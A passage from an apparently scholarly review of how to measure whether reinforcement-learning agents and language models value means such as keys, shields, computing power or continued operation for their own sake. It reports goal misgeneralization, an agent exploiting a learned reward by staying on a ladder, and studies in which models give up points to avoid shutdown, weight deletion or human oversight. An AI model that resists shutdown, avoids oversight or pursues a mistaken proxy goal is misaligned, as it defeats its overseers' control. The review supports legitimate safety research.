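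The first check rules out the reversed agent, provided that the way the agent weighs points doesn't reverse when a key appears. No test on coins or sham items can establish this condition, because an agent could handle every other object perfectly and still make a mistake specific to keys. Its choices would then match those of an agent that values keys.

If a mistake specific to keys disappears when the experimenter changes the key's position, its label or the action that obtains it, the agent doesn't value keys in any general sense. If the mistake survives all these changes, the agent will keep giving up points for keys just as if it valued them, and the trainers will lose the same amount. The difference between a mistake and a preference could still matter for fixing the agent, since a clearer display might correct a mistake but probably not a preference.

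### Planting a known value

The experimenter can also check the whole procedure by applying it to a test agent with a known intrinsic value. The simplest is a program that calculates the best route with a bonus of, say, half a point for each key, and then makes errors at a set rate. One researcher sets the bonus and the error rate, and another, who doesn't know either, runs the test and estimates the bonus.

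Several planted values are more informative than one, because different faults distort them differently.

| Planted value | Estimate from a sound test | Estimate when errors add a constant | Estimate when the agent halves every charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |

If the estimate is 0.3 for an agent that places no intrinsic value on the means, errors alone can produce an estimate of that size. Estimates that start at zero but rise twice as fast as the planted values suggest that the agent underreacts to losses in end-goal performance. The experimenter can correct for either fault as long as it is the same size in the agent being studied.

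Agents with a planted value of zero also show how often the procedure raises a false alarm. They should vary in their lapses and noise, and some should take objects out of habit. If the procedure finds no intrinsic value in any of 60 such agents, its false-alarm rate for agents of that kind is probably below 5%, because a procedure with a 5% rate would raise no false alarms in 60 agents only about one time in 20. The experimenter should then run agents with a planted value of half a point to check that the procedure can detect intrinsic value, since a procedure that never detects any would also raise no false alarms.

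A simulated agent can be used to test the statistics but not the maze. To test the maze, the experimenter has to train a network and reward it for keys as well as chests, much as Mao and colleagues gave three agents different weights on a partner's reward. The planted value is then less certain, because a reward of half a point per key doesn't guarantee that the network comes to value keys at half a point. During training, it might rarely have faced a choice where so small a reward made a difference. If the test estimates 0.2 points per key, either the test or the training may be at fault. To help find out which, the experimenter can run the same test in the same mazes on a simulated agent that values keys at exactly half a point. If the test recovers that value, the training becomes the more likely cause.

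Success with planted agents supports a measurement on a new agent only if the new agent makes similar errors. The experimenter can compare the agents' lapse rates, noise and choices about coins, and plant agents that match the new one on all three. This comparison would still miss an error that the new agent makes only with keys, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

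## Experiments on agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers have trained several agents that keep pursuing a means after it no longer helps them. They designed most of these experiments to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, so they didn't increase step by step how much end-goal performance the agent had to sacrifice to get the means. The experiments still contain enough detail for a rough estimate of what some of the agents gave up, and one comes close to a test that increases the sacrifice in steps.

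### Surplus keys at a low price

Langosco and colleagues adapted their keys-and-chests maze from a suite of simple video games. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

The discount factor was 0.999, so each extra step takes about 0.1% off later rewards. Langosco and colleagues don't report how long the detours were, so estimating the reward lost to them requires assuming a length. The table shows how much reward the agent gives up for each of the three surplus keys in a hypothetical maze with six keys and three chests worth 10 points each.

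| Extra steps per surplus key | Only the last chest has to wait | All three chests have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 points | 0.30 points |
| 20 | 0.19 points | 0.58 points |
| 40 | 0.38 points | 1.13 points |

Even on the longest detours, the agent gives up little more than a tenth of a chest per key. The experiment therefore puts a lower bound of somewhere between 0.1 and 1.1 points on how much the agent would sacrifice for a key. It sets no upper bound, because agents that valued a key at 1.2 points or at 50 would all have collected every key.

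The agent gave up little end-goal performance to collect keys, but its choices clearly favoured them. An indifferent agent would probably have left many of the keys that lay off its route, and Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour in several training runs. The experiment doesn't show how strongly the agent favoured keys, because collecting one never required a large sacrifice in performance.

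The result also doesn't show why the agent collects surplus keys. In training, every key could open a chest, so the agent had never met a surplus one. If it still expects each key to open a chest, it should accept delays that lose it up to 10 points, and it would behave in the test mazes exactly as it did. An agent that habitually heads for any key in view would behave the same way.

A test in which the agent must give up many points to take a surplus key would narrow down the possibilities. The experimenter could place an agent that already holds a key at a fork, with the last chest down one branch and a surplus key down the other. A gate would close behind the agent once it chose. Taking the surplus key would then lose it 10 points instead of a fraction of a point. An agent with a weak attachment to keys would go to the chest, provided it had learned about gates beforehand.

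The agent lost far more than the table shows when it chased the keys in the inventory display. If one chest was still shut, it lost all 10 points. But it may never have faced a choice that seemed to sacrifice 10 points. If it mistook the displayed keys for real ones a few steps away, heading for them would have seemed to sacrifice well under 1% of the chest's value each time. It could have lost the whole chest through a long series of these seemingly small sacrifices.

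### Measuring the loss against a perfect agent

Langosco and colleagues also report that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes. That difference doesn't measure how much reward the agent lost by collecting surplus keys, because chests are scarcer in the test mazes and even a perfect agent might earn less there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring regret, which compares each agent's score with the best possible score in the same maze. Most of their training mazes had three keys and ten chests, while a small share had ten keys and three chests. They varied that share from one maze in 100,000 to one in ten, and for comparison they trained some agents on none of these mazes and others only on them. They then tested all the agents on mazes with surplus keys.

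Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes collected too many keys unless mazes with surplus keys made up around a tenth of training. The agents that over-collected had still learned, since they scored well in mazes with many chests and would have scored well in the test mazes if the reward had been for collecting keys.

Training can leave such behaviour in place because it only brings an agent close to the best average score. If surplus keys appear in 1% of mazes and the agent loses a tenth of its reward in each of those, its average falls by only 0.1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the share of mazes where the two goals lead to different behaviour is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, an agent can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still count as nearly optimal. The proof shows only that this can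 happen, but it suggests that an agent with an excellent overall score may still sacrifice a lot of end-goal performance to keep acquiring a means in situations that were rare in training.

The researchers also tried training methods that find the mazes where the agent's regret is highest and use them more often. The most flexible method also made similar mazes by slightly editing these. When an exact solver calculated the regret, this method prevented the over-collection even when only one in 100,000 mazes from the generator had surplus keys. With a less reliable estimate based on the agent's own best run, it did worse than random sampling.

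These results don't distinguish an intrinsic value from a mistaken belief. An agent that stops over-collecting may have stopped valuing keys, or it may have learned that surplus keys open nothing, and its regret falls in both cases. But the agents would be good subjects for a test of how much end-goal performance they give up for a key, because they differ mainly in how often they met surplus keys. If that amount falls gradually with more exposure to surplus keys, an agent that has stopped collecting distant keys may still take nearby ones, which a test that only counts keys in one set of mazes could miss.

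Regret is also an imperfect measure of how much an agent would sacrifice for a key, because it covers every way of falling short, including clumsy navigation, and grows with the number of surplus keys on offer. An agent can lose whole chests if it is still collecting keys when the 128 steps run out, even though it would have given up very little for any single key. A fairer comparison would run the same agent through each maze twice, once as designed and once with the seven surplus keys removed. If its regret is 0.9 points higher with the surplus keys present, each one adds about 0.13 points on average. The experimenter would then have to vary the distance to the keys to find out how much more the agent would have given up.

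### Shields after the monsters have gone

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied a means that stops being useful partway through an episode. Their agent moved around a 14 by 14 grid that started with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for each collision with a monster, unless it was carrying a shield, in which case it lost nothing and both the monster and the shield disappeared. It could carry up to ten shields and earned no points for picking them up. The best strategy was to focus on shields while monsters remained, then on apples.

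The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. For each training length, they trained ten agents, dropped the best and the worst, and ran the other eight through 100 episodes each. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, and trained agents have often destroyed them all soon afterwards. The agents trained on 25-step episodes had therefore seldom seen a grid without monsters.

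In the long test episodes, these agents collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps. Shah and colleagues plot both counts over the episode but give no totals, so the number of apples lost per extra shield is unknown. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moved at random. That rate is a useful baseline for how many shields an agent picks up just by walking over them.

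The agents may collect extra shields because they value shields as ends in themselves, or because they still expect monsters. Suppose an agent can collect an apple worth one point every ten steps, so that it gives up half a point by making a five-step detour for a shield. An agent that gives each shield an intrinsic value of 0.6 points will make the detour. An agent that values only its score will also make the detour if it estimates a 60% chance that the shield will save it from losing a point.

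Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit the short training episodes, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present. They place the 25-step agents in the middle because these agents still collected a fair number of apples, which suggests a limit to what the agents would give up for a shield. But they define a goal only by behaviour, so this placement doesn't show whether a belief about monsters lay behind the preference.

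The experimenter can use the limit of ten shields to separate the explanations. An agent that already holds ten gains no protection from another, however many monsters it expects. If it still makes detours for shields, and it has learned the limit, then expecting monsters can't be the reason. The agent's input includes the number of shields it holds, but an agent trained on 25-step episodes may rarely have reached ten, so the experimenter would first have to give it practice with a full inventory. Raising the penalty for a collision, as in the stakes test, would also help if the agent had learned to read the size of the penalty from the display.

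Another option is to read the agent's expectations from its critic's predictions of reward, but the agent's actions may not follow those predictions. Langosco and colleagues studied an agent in a different game that had learned to run to the right-hand end of each level because the coin was always there. Its critic predicted the most reward when the agent was touching the end wall. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The shield agents' critic could likewise predict no benefit from a shield while the part of the network that chooses actions kept steering them toward one.

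The 25-step agents had little practice at gathering apples in an empty grid, so some of their shortfall may be due to lower skill rather than to collecting shields. Testing them in a grid with no monsters or shields would show how many apples they can collect. Any further drop when the shields are put back would be the number of apples they give up to collect shields.

In a different environment, Shah and colleagues found an agent that kept using a means even though this hurt its performance much more obviously. The agent had to visit five coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. During training, an expert program visited the spheres in the correct order, so following it was a good way to earn reward. In the test, the researchers replaced the expert with a program that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent still followed it and lost more and more points, whereas moving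 at random or standing still would usually have earned 0 or 1.

This agent was clearly choosing between options of quite different value. Its input included its past reward, so it had the information to notice that following no longer worked. It may still have expected the next sphere to be the right one, because in training a guide had always been worth following. The researchers could have varied the lost reward in steps, using guides that choose the wrong sphere 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, and recorded the error rate at which the agent stops following.

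### Helping across a widening desert

Mao and colleagues tested whether an agent helps another because it values the other's reward. They reasoned that such an agent should keep helping even as helping requires a larger sacrifice, so they varied the size of the sacrifice by degrees.

Two agents live in a world with red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, earns the same reward from either colour and can't tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The researchers counted a helping event each time the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it.

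To make the tall agent give up eating time to help, they put the yellow fruit at the top of the map and the red fruit at the bottom, separated by a desert with no fruit. The tall agent couldn't eat while crossing. In training, the desert's width was either 0 or an odd number of cells up to 15. In the test, it was an even number of cells from 0 to 20.

The researchers trained three tall agents with a built-in concern for their partner. Each agent's reward was

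own reward − weight × lead,

where the lead is the amount by which the agent's own recent reward exceeds its partner's, or zero if it is behind. The weights were 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert widened, the agent with the weight of 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with 0.5. The agent with 0.25 stopped helping altogether once helping became costly.

The number of helping events therefore followed the order of the weights. This is encouraging, because a test of motivation should at least rank agents correctly when the experimenter has built the motivation in. But the evidence is weak, because there was only one agent for each weight, and three agents would fall in the right order by chance one time in six.

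The researchers drew no conclusion about motive because they had not compared the results with a behaviour that doesn't involve helping. They suspected that if they removed the short agent, the tall agents would probably not distinguish the two situations and would behave as before. A practical comparison would put extra fruit for the tall agent itself on the far side of the desert and record how wide the desert is when the agent stops crossing.

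Several details of the design would need to change before the width of the desert could serve as a price:

- The researchers counted helping events per episode. Longer crossings leave time for fewer of them, so the count can fall even if the agent is just as willing to help.
- A width in cells isn't a loss of reward. If the tall agent normally eats a fruit every five steps, crossing a ten-cell desert and returning costs it four fruits. If it helps four times before going back, each helping event costs one fruit.
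- When the desert has zero width, the two colours grow side by side. Any wider desert separates them, so the first step in cost also changes the layout. This could explain why the least concerned agent stopped helping so abruptly.
- The tall agent sees only nine cells ahead. Across a wider desert it can't see its partner from its own side, and it may stop helping because it doesn't notice the need.
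- Each tall agent trained alongside a short agent. If a tall agent rarely helped, its partner had little reason to learn to ask for help, and some of the difference between the agents may lie in their partners.

The weights also don't directly determine how many fruits each agent should give up to help once. They only rank the agents by how strongly they are penalized for being ahead. The agent's recent reward is a running total that keeps 97.5% of its value from one step to the next. A fruit that the tall agent eats while it is ahead therefore adds to its lead on every later step, by 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² and so on, which comes to 40. With a weight of 0.25, the penalties eventually add up to ten times the reward from the fruit, before any discounting and as long as the agent stays ahead. Even the agent with the lowest weight would do better by not eating while it was ahead, and it could avoid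 the penalty by eating less as well as by helping. To check a measured sacrifice against a known value, an experimenter would do better to add a fixed reward for each helping event.

### How a small value can cause a large loss

Even an accurate measurement of the sacrifice in one environment can be a poor guide to the damage in another. Marklund and colleagues show how this can happen with a three-state example. The agent earns nothing in the common state, loses 1 point per step in the second state (the means), and earns a large reward *M* in the third (the end goal). At each step, it can try to move on or stay where it is. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability *ε*, and moving on from the means always leads to the end goal. From there the agent returns to the common state.

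An agent that always moves on spends an average of 1/*ε* steps in the common state, then one step at the means and one at the end goal. With *M* = 20 and *ε* = 0.02, a full cycle takes an average of 52 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points. This is about 0.37 points per step, the most any strategy can earn. The worst strategy is to go to the means and stay there, losing a point on every step.

Now suppose the agent acts on a slightly wrong reward, which gives it *p* points per step at the means instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Staying at the means brings it *p* per step, and moving on brings it an average of (*p* + *M*)/(1/*ε* + 2). Staying is better, by the agent's own standard, when

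*p* > *Mε*/(1 + *ε*).

For *M* = 20 and *ε* = 0.02, the threshold is about 0.39. Since the true reward at the means is −1, the agent has to overvalue each step there by about 1.39 points, or 7% of the reward at the end goal, before it stays. It then gets the worst possible score, −1,000 over 1,000 steps, when it could have earned about 365. An agent that overvalues each step by 1.38 points still moves on every time and loses nothing.

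Marklund and colleagues also express the error as a mixture of each state's true reward and its value, meaning the reward that an agent in that state can expect later on. The means has a low reward but a high value because it leads straight to the end goal. In this example, a mixture with a little over 7% value is enough to keep the agent at the means.

The threshold depends on how hard it is to reach the end goal again.

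| Chance of leaving the common state per step | Best average score per step | Extra value per step at which the agent stays at the means | Loss over 1,000 steps if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.75 points | 7.67 points | 5,750 points |
| 10% | 1.58 points | 2.82 points | 2,583 points |
| 2% | 0.37 points | 1.39 points | 1,365 points |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 1.02 points | 1,019 points |

An agent that places an extra value of 1.5 points on each step at the means performs perfectly in the first two environments and as badly as possible in the last two. A researcher who tested it only where the end goal was easy to reach would see perfect performance. A researcher who measured how many points it would give up for a single step at the means would find 1.5, and might dismiss that as trivial beside a reward of 20. In the last two environments, however, the agent's behavior depends on how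 1.5 points per step compares with the low average reward per step from repeatedly pursuing the end goal, rather than with the reward of 20.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment dangerous in this way. The agent can't return often to high-reward states, and it can return often to a state that leads to them but earns less than average. They find both features in an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which the game ends. Ibarz and colleagues trained the agent with a reward function they had fitted to human judgements, and this function rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

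An accepted price can still limit the possible loss if the experimenter also knows how much of the means an environment offers. Suppose an agent gives every unit of the means an intrinsic value of *w* points and chooses the course with the highest total by its own standard. Let *n* be the number of units it acquires, and *n*\* the number that an agent with no intrinsic value for the means would acquire on the way to the best possible score. The loss of end-goal performance can't then exceed

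*w* × (*n* − *n*\*).

If the loss were any larger, the agent would have preferred the other course. In a maze with seven surplus keys, an agent that values each at half a point can lose at most 3.5 points because of them. In the three-state example, each step at the means counts as one unit. An agent that stays there for 1,000 steps acquires about 981 more units than it needs. It values each at 1.39 points, so it can lose at most about 1,365 points, which is the loss in the table.

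The same reasoning applies to keys that keep reappearing. Suppose an agent in an endless episode with a discount factor of 0.999 could open a 10-point chest at once, but a new surplus key appears every five steps. Waiting five steps lowers the chest's discounted value by about 0.05 points. An agent that values a key at 0.06 points will therefore fetch the next key first, then face the same choice again, so it will never open the chest. In the mazes that Langosco and colleagues used, the number of keys was fixed, so an attachment that weak would have made the agent collect only the nearest surplus keys and lose almost no reward.

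The limit holds only if the agent values each unit equally and that value stays the same across environments. An agent that values keys less after the first few will lose less than the formula allows. If the value it places on each key grows with the size of the reward, as people's liking for control seems to, the agent can lose more in an environment with larger rewards than the value measured in a small maze would suggest.

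## Experiments on language models

In most experiments on language models, a prompt describes a game or a purchase, and the model answers with a number, a letter, or a yes or no. Researchers can test thousands of settings this way, but the model loses only imaginary points or money. The studies closest to a key test examine whether a model will give up part of its score to keep its computing power, its capabilities or its ability to go on running, all of which are means to almost any goal.

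### Giving up a point to avoid a consequence

The design comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, which uses a game where picking 3 instead of 2 earns a model an extra point but also brings pain, according to the prompt. The researchers described the pain either by number, from 1 to 10, or in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They ran each version 50 times on each of nine models. On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ took the extra point when the pain was low and gave it up once the pain passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 gave it up at every intensity. In a second game, picking 2 brought pleasure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose the points.

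Some of the answers on the verbal scale are hard to explain as a trade-off between pain and points. Command R+ gave up the third point at intermediate levels but took it again when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of runs when the pain was "extremely intense", but in only 8% when it was "excruciating".

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with consequences that might matter more to an AI system. In five games, a model that picked 3 would lose computing power, lose its latest capabilities, be under human oversight, be shut down, or risk the deletion of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), depending on the game. In a sixth game, picking 2 earned it free time. Each consequence had eleven levels, from 0 to 10, and each of eight models answered 50 times at every level. At level 0 the consequence did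 not happen, so the researchers could check whether a model was reacting to the mere mention of it.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models with six consequences, which gave 48 combinations. In 23 of them, the level of the consequence had a statistically significant effect on the choice. They counted only five of the 48 as coherent trade-offs, one gradual and four abrupt. They classified another 17 as weak and found no trade-off in the remaining 26. Gemini 1.5 Pro never changed its answer in any of the six games.

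The count of five is probably too low, because even a small irregularity could keep a model from being classified as coherent. Its choices had to move in the same direction at every step from level 0 to level 10. If a model's true chance of taking the third point falls from 50% at one level to 45% at the next, and it gives 50 answers at each level, there is still about a 27% chance that the observed rate rises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always giving one answer to never giving it as the level of capability restriction increased, but its trade-off was classified as weak because the change was not steady.

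The problem with the measure of effect size is that it depends on where a model switches, because it compares the average choice at levels 0 to 5 with the average at levels 6 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both switched completely when the consequence was deletion. Opus 4.1 switched as soon as the level rose above 0 and scored 0.58, while Sonnet 4.5 switched between levels 4 and 5 and scored 2.89.

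Some of the significant effects, however, are doubtful evidence of trade-offs. The reported coefficients for GPT-4o and shutdown give a fitted chance of only about 10% that the model takes the third point at level 0. The model usually gave up a point to avoid a shutdown that would not happen, and it gave up the point even more often at higher levels. It may have been reacting to the word "shutdown". The prompt about lost capabilities also mistakenly explains the 0-to-10 scale in terms of shutdown time. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the study's only gradual trade-off in response to that prompt, so it isn't clear which consequence the model was weighing.

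### Varying a consequence and varying a cost

These games always set the sacrifice at one point and vary only the consequence, so they measure how severe the consequence must be before a model gives up the point.

Let *D*(*x*) be the number of points a model would give up to avoid a consequence at level *x*. Varying the consequence finds the level at which

*D*(*x*) = 1.

An experimenter can measure *D*(*x*) at any level by varying how many points the model has to give up, as in a key test. Suppose *D*(*x*) is *x*/4 for one model and *x*²/16 for another. Both switch at level 4 in the one-point game, but at level 8 the first would give up 2 points and the second 4. Collecting more answers to the one-point game would locate the switch more precisely but wouldn't reveal this difference.

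The one-point game is also poorly suited to detecting weak values. A model that takes the third point at every level might give up nothing to avoid the consequence, or it might give up 0.9 points. Both cases count as combinations with no trade-off.

The deletion game allows a rough conversion into points because its levels are probabilities, with level 10 meaning certain deletion. If a model treats a 50% chance of deletion as half as bad as certain deletion, the number of points it would give up to avoid certain deletion is 1 divided by the probability at which it switches. Opus 4.1 gave up the point at a 10% risk, so it should be willing to give up more than 10 points to avoid certain deletion. Sonnet 4.5 accepted a 40% risk and refused 50%, so its figure is between 2 and 2.5 points.

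Taken literally, that means Sonnet 4.5 would agree to guaranteed deletion for three extra points. It seems more likely that the model followed a simple rule, such as refusing any risk of 50% or more. An experimenter could test this by keeping the risk at 50% and raising the reward for accepting it.

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, had six models decide whether a user should accept money for waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving an electric shock, and varied both the payment and the amount of discomfort. For a 60-minute wait, the payment at which a model accepted half the time ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These prices measure what a model would accept on someone else's behalf.

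Llama 3.3 70B shows why it helps to vary both the payment and the wait. Its price for a 60-minute wait was €0.96, but it also accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. An experimenter who offered €1 and varied only the wait would conclude that the model tolerates about five hours, while one who offered €0.90 would find that it usually refuses even one hour. The model seems to have responded mainly to whether the payment reached about €1 and hardly at all to the length of the wait.

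Cedro and colleagues also found that each model, in at least one scenario, rejected or undervalued money that involved no inconvenience. When asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious, and a model might refuse a free key for the same reason. Some models also turned down payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 more often than nearby amounts. The points a model must give up for a key should therefore include some amounts that aren't round, such as 3.7.

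### Telling the model that the game is over

A model may avoid shutdown only because it could not earn points while switched off. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues added a sentence stating that this was the game's final round. They collected ten answers at each level from the six models still available. If a model had avoided a consequence only to protect its later score, it should now tolerate higher levels of that consequence, which would raise its switching point.

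The table gives the switching points for the four models that responded to several consequences, first in the original game and then in the final round.

| Consequence | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3.9, then 2.6 | 4.1, then 7.8 | 4.5, then 3.5 | 1.1, then 0.7 |
| Shutdown | below 0 both times | above 10 both times | 3.0, then 0.9 | 0.5, then 0.9 |
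| Lost capabilities | 6.3, then 9.0 | above 10, then no clear effect | 4.6, then 2.9 | 5.2, then 6.6 |
| Less computing power | 2.3 both times | above 10, then no clear effect | 1.4 both times | 6.6, then 7.7 |
| Human oversight | 7.3, then 3.8 | no clear effect either time | 3.8, then 1.4 | 8.5, then 8.6 |

GPT-5 tolerated a much higher risk of deletion in the final round, as the instrumental explanation predicts, but Sonnet 4.5 became less willing to risk deletion or shutdown, the opposite of the prediction. Sonnet 4.5's final-round results for computing power and oversight are identical to the last digit, so one of them may be a copying error. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little, and Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that its choices reflect stable values rather than a strategy for earning points.

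That conclusion depends on whether the model expected later rounds in the original game, whose prompt never mentions them. If Gemini 2.5 Pro already assumed there was only one round, the extra sentence gave it no new information. Announcing the final round also removes only the reasons to avoid deletion that come from the game. A model that cares about helping users still has a reason to avoid deletion, because a deleted model can't help future users.

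Mikaelson and colleagues regard GPT-5's response to lost capabilities as the clearest support for the instrumental explanation, because the effect was no longer statistically significant in the final round. However, the slope hardly changed (from −0.20 to −0.16), while the number of answers fell by four fifths. With that few answers, even the original slope would probably not have been significant (*p* of about 0.06).

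A stronger version of the test would tell the model how many rounds remain and how many it would miss if it were shut down. The model can always earn 2 points safely by picking 2, so missing even one later round loses at least 2 points, while picking 3 now gains only 1. A model that only maximizes points should therefore avoid the shutdown whenever it would miss a round, and accept it in the last round. Its choice should reverse completely between the two prompts, which would be much easier to detect than a small shift in the switching point.

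### Do the answers respond to price and amount?

Economists often need to know what people would pay for something that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. They can't check people's answers against a market price, so they check whether the answers change sensibly with the price and the amount offered. In a slope test, fewer people should agree to buy as the price rises. In a scope test, people should be willing to pay at least as much for a larger amount as for a smaller amount that it contains. The one-point games are a kind of scope test, since they vary the size of the consequence while keeping what the model would have to give up fixed.

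Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied these tests to six models, using a published survey about water quality in American rivers. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a clean-up policy that would raise its taxes by $20 to $3,000 a year for five years. The researchers varied the policy, the region and the household's income, and collected ten votes for every combination, 16,200 in all.

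Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini failed the slope test at an income of $75,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its votes on local and distant watersheds, even when the tax was $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that tax. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra produced clear demand curves, with yes votes falling to 0% and 8%, respectively, at the highest tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the watershed was distant, but voted yes at almost any tax when it was their household's own.

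Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o also failed five of eight scope comparisons. The full study region contains the household's local watershed, so cleaning the region should be worth at least as much as cleaning the watershed alone, but in these five cases the models valued it less. For one policy, at an income of $35,000, the fitted estimates for Sonnet 4.5 were $919 for the region and $1,620 for the watershed. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scope comparison that the researchers could score.

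Alexander and Kling point out that the adviser's role makes failures easier to interpret. A person might have an unusual preference, but an adviser who recommends being willing to pay less for strictly more has made a mistake. By the same reasoning, these votes show how a model judges a household's interests and can't show whether the model has an attachment of its own.

Voting yes at every price doesn't show that a model values clean rivers without limit. When the researchers asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though the household in that version was richer. A model may simply tend to say yes. The order of the options could also have contributed, since the researchers always listed "No" before "Yes" and have not yet tried the reverse.

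Passing the tests doesn't prove careful weighing either, since a model could produce falling demand by recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant rivers. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed the same tests of slope and scope, but their estimates were about four and six times as high, respectively, as those from the human survey.

The scope test is easy to apply to keys. The experimenter can offer one surplus key or a bundle of three, testing the same range of sacrifices in end-goal performance for each offer. A model that values each key for itself should give up at least as much for the bundle as for the single key, unless additional keys get in its way. If it gives up less, its choices probably don't reflect a stable value for keys.

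The description of an option can change how much a language model will pay for it, even when the option stays the same. In Reusens and colleagues' study of hotel-room choices, Llama 3.3 70B's willingness to pay for access to the hotel club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 a night when the researchers removed a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails. A sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled what Gemini-3.1-Pro would pay for a harbour view, and more than quadrupled the figure for GPT-4o and Llama. The breakfast clause described real benefits, so its effect is easier to justify than that of the sentence about boats and sunsets.

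The order of the options affected the hotel prices too. When the researchers swapped the two rooms in every pair, GPT-4o's price for a harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, and Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193.

Estimates can fail even when a model follows one rule only most of the time. Gemini-3.1-Pro always took the cheaper room for a student on a tight budget, while Llama and GPT-4o did so in more than 95% of the pairs. Their few exceptions determined all the other estimated prices, and the estimate from Llama's choices was that the student would pay HK$190 to avoid access to the club.

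### Charging a model for its preferred topic

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, studied what three Claude models did as well as what they said. They first asked the models what they would like to talk about. They then built a text environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's preferred topics, one had coding problems, one had repetitive tasks, and one had criticism of the model. The model could move between rooms, read letters or wait.

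In some sessions, the researchers charged entry fees after the model had read four letters. The model received 200 coins, and entry cost 20 coins for the preferred room and 2 for the room with criticism. In other sessions, the model instead earned 2 coins for entering the preferred room and 20 for entering the room with criticism. The table shows the average number of letters each model read in those two rooms over ten sessions.

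| Model | Room | No coins | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Preferred | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Criticism | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Preferred | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Preferred | about 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Criticism | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Under all three conditions, Opus 4 read more letters in its preferred room than in the room with criticism. The preferred topics made up 42% of its reading without coins and 36% with fees. For Sonnet 4, the share fell from 55% to 28%. Tagliabue and Dung still consider 28% high, since the preferred room cost ten times as much as the cheapest one.

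The coins make that comparison less informative. The models had no stated use for coins and no reason to save them, so they may have treated 20 coins no differently from 2. The fee was also charged for each entry to a room, so a model that stayed and read all 20 letters would pay one coin per letter, while a model that left after each letter would pay 20 per letter. Sonnet 4 didn't seem to take into account that it could stay, and Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty.

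The totals also include the four letters that each model read before the fees began. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each started in the preferred room in 80% of these sessions. Sonnet 4 read an average of 3.8 preferred letters per session, so most of those letters could have been free. Counting only the letters a model reads after the fees begin, and charging for each one, would give a much clearer result.

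The models' response to the rewards may be more relevant to a test of useless means, because the coins had no use in the environment. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the room with criticism, often without reading anything, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Sonnet 4 collected 1,162 in one session.

However, collecting coins doesn't seem to have reduced how much Sonnet 3.7 read. It read about 10 letters per session without coins and about 12 with rewards. In nearly all test runs without coins, it stopped exploring after five to seven minutes and waited for the rest of the session, so it had little else to do with the time. Even a very weak attraction to coins could explain this behaviour, just as it could explain picking up a surplus key when doing so sacrifices nothing. The behaviour could also come from an assumption that coins count towards a score, as they do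 in many games. The experimenter could distinguish a weak attraction from a strong one by removing a letter that the model would otherwise read each time it goes to collect coins.

### Valuing a situation for what it leads to

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked more directly whether models value things as means. They showed each model pairs of short descriptions of the world, in both orders, and asked which the model would prefer. From many of these choices, they estimated a utility for each description, a measure of how strongly the model favours it over the others.

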